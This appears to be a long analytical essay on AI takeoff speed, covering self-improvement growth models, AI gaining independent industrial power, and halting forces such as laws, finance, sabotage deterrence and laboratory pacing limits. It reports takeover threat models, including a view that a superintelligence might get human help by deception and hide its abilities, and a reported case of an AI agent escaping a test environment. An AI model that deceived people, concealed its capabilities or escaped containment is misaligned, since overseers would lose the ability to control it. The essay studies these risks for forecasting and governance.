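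The model therefore predicts a one-off jump with each new generation of AI, rather than the lasting acceleration that standard models predict. Once agents have made the discoveries within their reach, human progress continues at its old proportional rate from a better starting point. Progress might still look smooth from outside, because companies release models often and human discoveries can open up new work for agents.

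Several experiments fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two improvements credited to AI each cut training time by about 1%, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, cut it by 21%. METR's agents also stopped making progress on this task after a few thousand dollars of spending.

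*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found a possible reason. Its agents began with varied ideas, but once they found something that worked, they mostly adjusted settings and combined existing models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly treated a standard way of changing the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough.

Better organisation can raise some of these plateaus without a better model. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team of four agents using a technique called forgetting beat the strongest alternative on all four tasks, by 1.9% to 15%. These gains are useful but small compared with the orders of magnitude in the headroom estimates.

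Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if every apple picked makes the next robot taller. Self-improvement sustains itself only where apples are dense enough just above the robot's reach. For example, if picking another 1% of the apples raises its reach by 0.5% of the tree's height, the next 1% of height must hold more than 2% of the apples. Otherwise each step up is smaller than the last. A sparse patch can stop the robot even if the branches above it are full, which is one way the early stall on Ord's list could happen. The stall need not be permanent, because people could carry the robot past the gap.

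Nobody has mapped the tree, and the paper presents this version of the model as a proof of concept. The model's main weakness as a guide to takeoff is that it leaves out AI's help to human researchers. If agents also made people pick ten times as fast, the human part of the curve would not continue at its old rate.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI self-improvement could also keep accelerating while most of AI's abilities level off, because it needs only the skills that improve AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities are those that matter for the wider economy, and many are hard to train because nobody can easily check whether the AI did well.

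Suppose the feedback loops for software efficiency add up to 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency always improves broad capabilities by the same percentage, they accelerate too. But suppose that percentage shrinks by 0.3% with every 1% rise in efficiency. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the laboratory would see efficiency accelerate while its customers saw the growth of capabilities slow down.

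Some measures of AI can hide this. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, which grows tenfold when an AI's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, and tenfold again when it rises to 99.99%. It would become infinite if the AI never failed, even though the AI would only have become perfectly reliable at those tasks. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has a similar problem. Ord notes that an AI with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

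In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tackled research questions from two AI papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents wrote impressive literature reviews and ran hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They made some interesting minor findings but did not substantively answer either question. They also settled on unpromising approaches too soon, although the organisers had set a minimum exploration time to prevent this. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but these are failures of judgement that faster coding wouldn't fix.

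Narrow progress could still spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. This could quickly improve the abilities that had lagged behind. A long plateau in broad capabilities could therefore end abruptly, with little earlier sign of it in AI's work outside the laboratory.

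## Acquiring physical power without human help

Self-improving software runs on chips that people make, house and power. Once a laboratory has got all it can from its existing hardware, it may have to wait years for new factories and power stations, unless AI can build them quickly itself. How soon it could do that depends on its independent physical power, meaning its ability to do such work without human labour or consent.

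### Three grades of physical power

The weakest grade of physical power is the kind an AI system can hire. With money, it can rent computers, buy goods and pay people to do physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

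The next grade is AI-run machines, where AI operates robots, vehicles and factories directly but people still build, supply or repair some of them. A robot warehouse that stops when a motor wears out belongs in this grade, however capable its software is.

The strongest grade is self-sufficient industry, which can maintain and copy itself without people. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra tests for this by asking whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings, and keep the power grid running. A later post there adds finer steps. AI is *adequate* at producing AI when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the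 people would increase output.

An AI that can do without human labour may still need human consent. A company might own a fully automated chain of mines and chip factories and still be able to switch it off. Conversely, an AI that controlled a government might face no effective opposition while relying on millions of human workers. Most estimates of industrial growth cover only labour, so they show how fast machines could multiply but not who would control them.

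### How AI pays for more hardware

AI that earns money can buy more hardware without needing robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a cycle in which chips run AI workers, the workers bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more chips. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could earn $20 an hour or more if it did the work of an office employee.

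This cycle may already have begun. Frontier AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. If the extra computing power caused all the extra revenue, each doubling of computing power would multiply revenue by about 2.3. That is probably an overestimate, because better algorithms and new customers also raised revenue.

The money buys better chips as well as more of them. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment, a higher ratio than any central estimate of r for software.

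The cycle relies on hired physical power and weakens as AI workers become plentiful. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, an extra chip would eventually earn less than it cost, because little useful thinking would be left to sell. Investors could pull out long before then.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and companies such as ASML that make the machines for printing chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the physical work of making chips, from mining to building and running the factories.

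| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | months to refit factories, then perhaps a year to print a new stock of chips | 65% | 6 powers of ten |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | 5 powers of ten, using energy on Earth |

The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call them very rough. They give 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one accelerating would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Their estimates are lower, which implies that whatever made one loop fall short would probably weaken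 the others too.

The loop with the most physical work is also the most likely to accelerate, because robots that can build robots don't need new ideas in order to multiply. Twice as many robots can build twice as many more, so their number grows exponentially even if their design stays the same, and improvements to the design make growth faster than exponential. In software, all growth has to come from discoveries. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in industry than in software. Scarce materials could reduce the returns, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

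But a loop that is likely to accelerate can still be slow. Suppose chip production first doubles in four years and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the last. Growth accelerates from the start, yet the first three doublings take almost ten years. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, progress accelerates only once all three loops are running. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast much later.

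Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains the reasoning behind the three percentages in words and refers readers to forthcoming mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

### Feedback between fields of research

Halperin, Houlden, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek published a growth model in a 2026 working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In the model, better technology in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as when AI software helps to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every field.

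Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the notation of Jones's equation, let f_ij be the percentage by which a 1% improvement in field j speeds up research in field i, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Let β_i be how quickly ideas get harder to find in field i. The condition is then

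ρ(F) > 1, where F_ij = f_ij / β_i

F is a table with one row and one column for each field, and ρ(F) is its largest eigenvalue. ρ(F) is roughly the factor by which a set of improvements multiplies when its effects pass once through the whole network. With only one field, F has a single entry, λ/β, which is the familiar r.

The strength of the links between fields can decide whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose software scores 0.7 on its own and chip technology 0.6. If chips help software with a strength of 0.5 and software helps chips with a strength of 0.4, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If both cross-effects were half as strong, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.88 and growth would slow down.

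Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation automates only 5% of research outside software, so it doesn't require anything close to self-sufficient industry. People could still do most of that research, and hired labor would be enough to turn extra income into laboratories and equipment.

That makes the result striking, but the simulation relies on trends in AI, the field where progress has been fastest. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI automates more tasks quickly enough. That condition is most doubtful for physical tasks, which AI has been slowest to automate.

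*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that use accumulated data to automate more and more tasks. In this model too, the outcome depends heavily on adding machines and buildings. If firms keep investing in them, output becomes infinite in finite time and the economy becomes fully automated, but if the stock of machines and buildings can't grow, growth stays finite.

### How fast robots and factories could double

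The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how much faster it could double if AI supplied unlimited cheap cognitive labor but physical technology did not improve.

They expect a one-off gain first, from AI directing human workers. Bringing ordinary manual workers up to the level of the best might double output, running every firm as well as the top firms might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together these changes could raise output roughly tenfold, although people would have to accept constant monitoring and many would have to change jobs. All of these gains depend on human workers, so they end when those workers can't get any more efficient.

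Beyond that point, growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The robots would also need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the human planners and engineers.

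Their main text settles on about a year, but their appendix concludes with "a few years", so the estimate is loose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that outside investors would rush to invest in anything so profitable, and the number of robots could then grow faster than the robots' earnings alone would allow.

Manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations and builders, which the $5.4 trillion leaves out. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates from these how fast an economy could grow at most if it made all its own inputs, including robots to replace its workers. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half the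 output, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. It therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already been automated, and getting to that point would take longer. In his model of the transition, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two. Input-output tables can show that such growth is consistent with known production methods, but nobody has tried to run an economy on those methods without workers.

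Growth could speed up later, because goods usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess from other industries that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase |
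|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 6 to 7 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 3.5 months | 5.8 years |
| No improvement | 12 months | 10 years |

The top row goes further than the evidence allows. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for robots, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Duckweed, a floating plant, doubles its mass in less than 48 hours. But robots, unlike these organisms, need chip factories to multiply, and one slow component could hold up all the rest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this problem for factories, machines and infrastructure that get cheaper more slowly than robots.

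The number of robots can also be a misleading measure of AI's independence from humans. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of human-shaped robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months, to match the human population by 2050. But factories with human staff could in principle produce that many, and a much smaller number of robots might run a complete production chain by themselves.

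### From superior intelligence to physical power

The argument that superintelligent AI would soon have its own industry relies on several premises:

1. AI that far surpasses people at thinking can also control machines.
2. It can design the technology it needs with few physical experiments.
3. Factories and suppliers can build those designs within months.
4. Energy and materials can keep up as the machines multiply.
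5. People either allow this or can't prevent it.

Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job should also be able to operate physical machines, because those jobs already require real-time control and a good sense of space and movement. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have worked through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, but the machines lacked a cheap and competent controller.

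The objection is Moravec's paradox, which is that skills people find easy, such as handling objects, can be very hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes about ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking. In it, AI automates the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. However, the example assumes that computing grows by only about 20% a year. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, as it has recently at frontier companies, AI would automate the thinking in about 2 years and the physical work in about 15, so the gap would still be long but would shrink from about 80 years to 13.

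Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are held back mainly by their brains or their bodies. Cotra thinks it is mostly brains, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee points to the human hand's sense of touch and to durability. A person can work for decades, but a robot that needs a factory repair every week is uneconomic. His example is Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

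The premise about experiments is harder to judge. As in AI research, better thinking can replace some experiments, but many facts about materials, cells and machines are unknown until somebody measures them. AI could save time on growing samples and running tests only by doing fewer tests or by running more of them at once, which requires laboratories.

Much practical knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn by trial and error. Her reply is stronger if chip workers spend years alongside AI during the takeoff than if the takeoff begins before AI has entered the factories.

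Construction time is the best-documented obstacle. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Even in wartime, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Supply chains add to the delay. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Their joints need precision gearboxes called reducers, and Denain and Rivière calculate that current reducer output could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. 80,000 Hours suggests that converting the world's car factories could yield 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. Even 100 million robots, at six planetary reducers each, would require about 200 times the current output of planetary reducers.

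Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to cause a huge jump in demand. In that scenario, they think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume human managers and mostly ignore robots building robots, so a superintelligent AI might exceed them, though it would still start with the factories and suppliers that people had already built.

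The need for energy would probably slow industrial growth more than it would limit industry's eventual size. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots if each used as little power as a human body. But power stations take a lot of capital and time to build, and Binder estimates that an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double instead of one. Minerals are unlikely to be a major constraint, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's tables and even a large rise in its cost would matter little.

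He also considers what happens if a few tasks can't be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works only if the workers can learn the remaining jobs and get to them. In Lee's example, a mine in Chile needs someone on site to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't. This is a strong objection to self-sufficient industry, but a weaker one to rapid growth with some human help.

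Binder doubts that any ban on an automated economy would last, because one could be built almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich. Even so, people would have years to object if AI had to build its industry in public.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Much of this gap comes from their disagreement about how quickly working prototypes will become cheap, durable machines in every part of the economy. Lee allows 10 to 20 years for that step alone, after somebody has built a robot with all the abilities of a human body.

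### Short and long routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, thinks a superintelligence could bypass most of these obstacles. Living cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves quickly from common materials. An AI that understood such machines well enough to design its own might need only a little human help at the start, which it could buy or get by deception. On this view, the size of the robot industry is almost no help in predicting when AI could act without people, and the AI would have good reason to hide its abilities until then.

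Biology gives strong evidence that fast self-copying machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that an AI could design new ones without a long series of experiments, since evolution had billions of years of trial and error. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much extra intelligence reduces the need for experiments, so the short route is possible but shouldn't be the default assumption.

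The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, expects acquiring physical power to take longer and to involve the whole economy. He thinks power comes from many innovations spread across many firms, so an AI project would have to trade for most of what it needed, while the firms it traded with kept improving too.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Hyperbolic growth*. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to know when people would reach space, automate fishing or cure a disease could have got within a few percent of the right answer by estimating only the date of the industrial revolution. He suggests that people today should forecast ambitious technologies by predicting when the world economy will have doubled a few more times.

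This is a good reason to doubt that one technology will advance far ahead of all the others. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because a few percent of 12,000 years is several centuries, longer than the time between the first steam locomotives and space flight. Christiano's method also works only if an AI can't take a route that needs few inputs from the rest of the economy, and Yudkowsky disputes that condition.

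### When software runs ahead of hardware

Burtsev models what happens if software improves faster than the infrastructure it needs. He divides the computing that the available infrastructure can support by the computing needed to run AI at a given level. He calls this ratio at the moment software reaches AGI "physical headroom", meaning spare capacity rather than the number of doublings left before a ceiling. A ratio of 8 means the infrastructure can support eight times the computing AGI needs, while 0.75 means it falls short by a quarter.

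Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing as AGI and that the supply of computing grows by about 28% a year. He applies these assumptions to his scenario with a feedback strength of 3. The times in the table follow from his equations.

| Supply of computing divided by need, when software reaches AGI | Years until AGI can run | Further years until ASI can run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
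| 2 | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 14.1 | 18.4 |

With a ratio of 8, hardware never delays AI. With a ratio of 2, there is enough computing for AGI, but ASI arrives almost four years after its software is ready. With a ratio of 0.75, hardware delays both. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and he assumes that hardware shortages don't slow software progress. In practice, an AI that lacked the hardware to run couldn't help with research, so the delays could be longer.

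Hardware matters more when software improves faster. In Burtsev's steepest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in about five months. If the supply of computing starts at eight times what AGI needs and grows by 28% a year, it would take ten years to reach what ASI needs. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, it would take two years. But if better algorithms reduced ASI's needs to eight times AGI's, ASI could run as soon as its software was ready.

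## Outside forces that can slow or stop a takeoff

Halting forces include hardware shortages, which can delay a takeoff that nobody opposes. They also include governments, voters, investors and rival states, which can delay or end one, and a laboratory's own managers when they hold back research for safety. For example, in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

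### How a halting force enters a growth model

The simplest way to slow or stop a takeoff is to cut one of its inputs. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, taking away half of a laboratory's chips slows progress by 43% if λ is 0.8. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 1.74 times as long, so the ten doublings that took 28 months take 49. But the growth exponent p is still 1.3, so progress still accelerates.

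A halting force can also cap capability at some level, which stops progress there until somebody lifts the cap. Or it can cap the rate of growth, so that progress continues but follows a different curve. For example, if a rule lets efficiency double no more than once every three months, the 28-month trajectory hits that limit at its fifth doubling, continues as an ordinary exponential and takes 36 months instead.

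Jafari and colleagues treat power caps, throttles on computing and evaluation gates (tests that a model must pass before work continues) as controls of this kind. If a(I) is the fastest growth that the controls allow when capability is I, reaching infinite capability takes at least

∫ dI / a(I)

added up over every level from today's upwards. If the total is infinite, capability can't reach a vertical asymptote. A cap on the percentage growth rate meets this condition, because each doubling takes at least a fixed time and there are infinitely many doublings. Jafari and colleagues describe such results as certifying safety, which is too generous. A rule that let AI double every afternoon would meet the condition too.

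The third kind of halting force is a risk that everything stops. Let h be the yearly rate of stops and S the probability that none has happened yet. In a short time dt, a fraction h × dt of the surviving takeoffs come to a stop, so dS/dt = −h × S. Since S starts at 1, the probability of finishing a takeoff that needs T years is

S = exp(−hT)

An h of 0.2 means an 18% chance of a stop in any one year, slightly less than 20% because a takeoff that has already stopped can't stop again. The table applies the formula to the three trajectories worked out earlier from Jones's equation.

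| Yearly rate of stops, h | 28-month takeoff finishes | 60-month takeoff finishes | 121-month takeoff finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 78% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 8% | 0.6% |

These rates are illustrative, since there is no record of past takeoffs to estimate the real rate from. The formula does show that outside resistance is more likely to stop a slow takeoff than a fast one. If the 28-month and 121-month trajectories were equally likely at the start and h were 0.2, about 82% of the takeoffs that finished would have followed the 28-month trajectory.

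It also treats the first stop as final, although the stops of 2026 were short. If each stop lasts D years and research then resumes where it left off, a takeoff takes T × (1 + hD) on average. With h at 0.2 and stops of six months, a 28-month takeoff would take about 31 months.

### Why h is unlikely to be constant

If h varies, the total of h over the whole takeoff replaces hT in the exponent, and a fast takeoff may lose its advantage. Suppose people react to progress itself, so that each doubling of efficiency adds 0.05 to the total, however long the doubling takes. Ten doublings add 0.5, and the takeoff has a 61% chance of finishing whether it lasts 28 months or 121.

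Slow institutions have the opposite effect. Suppose nothing can stop a takeoff in its first two years, after which h jumps to 1. The 28-month takeoff is then at risk for only four months and has a 72% chance of finishing, compared with about 1 in 3,000 for the 121-month takeoff.

Events in 2026 fit a mixture of the two. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, when officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months began to take them seriously. The government was restricting models by June. Congress had a draft bill that month and a formal one in July, but by 4 December it had passed none of its main proposals. Eight months had then passed since the Mythos announcement, while the last five doublings of the 28-month trajectory take just over seven months.

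Outsiders also need to see progress before they can respond to it. A laboratory that kept its best models for its own research would give them much less warning than one that sold them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators don't slow research themselves, but they could enable others to slow it sooner. For now, an h that rises with visible capability after a lag of several months seems a better default than a constant.

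### Laws on frontier models

Whether a law would restrain a self-improvement loop that needs only software depends mostly on whether the law covers research inside the laboratory or only the sale of the results. One bill before Congress could cover both research and sales.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Suspending development would stop a software loop directly. If only deployment were suspended, the laboratory would lose revenue but could still use the model to build the next one, unless the order covered internal use.

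A law could instead directly limit how fast capabilities grow, and this limit would apply to a software loop too. But new laws often take effect long after they pass. If one with an 18-month delay passed on the first day of the 28-month trajectory, AI would have made four of its ten doublings by the time the limit took effect, and the other six would otherwise take only ten more months.

A legal power also needs somebody able to use it. Under one proposed framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would assess models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a check binds only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories,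 the institute thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

Penalties are another weak point. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Training a frontier model costs far more, so a company in a close race might break the rules and pay the penalty.

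Federal law can lower h by overriding stricter state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock thought this made an otherwise good bill harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but mostly leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

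Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The potential loss of revenue is large enough to matter to a company that needs European customers. These powers are less certain to restrain research, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. If the exemption covers a laboratory's use of its own unreleased models, a software self-improvement loop in an American laboratory could largely escape European law until the company wanted to sell the results.

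### Data centres and finance

Voters and investors mainly affect the supply of new chips. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with computing held fixed, so by definition a halt in the growth of computing can't end it. A halt could still cause a long delay, depending on how strong the self-improvement loop is.

Suppose computing grows 3.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace at frontier companies, and all of it runs AI researchers.

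| | Ten doublings, computing growing 3.5-fold a year | Ten doublings, computing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Strong loop (r = 1.6) | 14 months | 28 months |
| Weak loop (r = 0.8) | 29 months | 121 months |

Freezing the number of chips makes the strong takeoff take twice as long and the weak one four times as long. So opposition to data centres has the most effect where a takeoff would have been fairly gradual anyway. If experiments also need chips, a freeze would more than double the length of the strong takeoff.

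A local vote against a data centre may reduce a company's computing power less than it seems to, because the company can often build elsewhere and lose only time. People who object to a new data centre because it would use electricity and water would also have little reason to object to a takeoff on chips already installed, so a software loop is unlikely to meet resistance from local votes.

A shortage of money can limit more than the purchase of new chips, because a laboratory also has to pay for electricity, staff and rented chips. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay, argues that investors can fund losses for a while but that sales must eventually justify the cost of training. It quotes Amodei explaining that he couldn't buy $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027 because his company would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold. The company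 would have bought twice as much computing as its income could support.

A fall in the price of AI shares would make it harder to raise money by selling them, which would hurt laboratories that run at a loss the most. A profitable laboratory could keep paying for research on the chips it has, even if it had to buy fewer new ones. By September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

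*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that laws, court cases and slow adoption will hold back AI's effects on the economy much more than they hold back improvements to the models. That seems right, and it is a good argument against a sudden economic transformation, but a weaker one against a steep takeoff in capability, because a laboratory with enough cash for 28 months can keep operating for that long even if customers are slow to adopt its products.

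### Sabotage and the threat of it

States can stop a rival's AI project more directly, through cyberattacks or other sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tried to race to superintelligence could therefore expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this balance mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They say they aren't advocating attacks. They think the threat already follows from what states can do, and they want to make it stable enough that nobody has to carry it out.

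Sabotage can cut computing or stop research, and the threat of it raises h. Sabotage would also constrain a software loop, which still runs in buildings and on networks that somebody can attack. But a rival would have difficulty noticing the loop in time. New power stations and chip factories show up on satellite images, but better algorithms on old chips don't, so the rival would need spies or inside access. It would also have more reason to attack as it fell further behind, so this is another case where assuming a constant h is misleading.

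*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but considers it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI development rather than slow it. Mutual deterrence also requires each side to accept slower progress of its own. The main risk the paper identifies is military escalation. If laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would make it dangerously unstable. Better security would then make small interruptions less likely without reducing the risk of a catastrophic one.

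### Limits proposed by the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already objected.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested measuring the pace by perplexity and basing industry-wide limits on it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely ones. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which pretraining is designed to reduce, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss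 of about 2.08.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

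In a growth model, such a limit caps the level of capability. It should restrain a software self-improvement loop better than a limit on chips would, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even when the number of chips stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

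The main gap in Pachocki's plan is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he objects that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is especially serious for takeoff because AI research requires coding and science. A laboratory could keep its base model just within the limit while the feedback loop continued through reinforcement learning. The plan would therefore need the other measurements it allows alongside loss.

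Anthropic will instead limit cycle time by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the delay may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait would make a 90-day round of improvement 16% longer, and would make a round 15 times as long if AI ever cut it to one day. By Ord's theorem, a fixed minimum cycle time also rules out an asymptote. But a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 rounds a year, which would be a 67-million-fold gain if each round doubled capability. A wait that applies only to new models may also miss improvements to the software around an old one.

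Anthropic also postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks is about 5% of a 28-month takeoff, but it is longer than a doubling takes near the end. In September, OpenAI had temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a test environment. Constantin reports that the company says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

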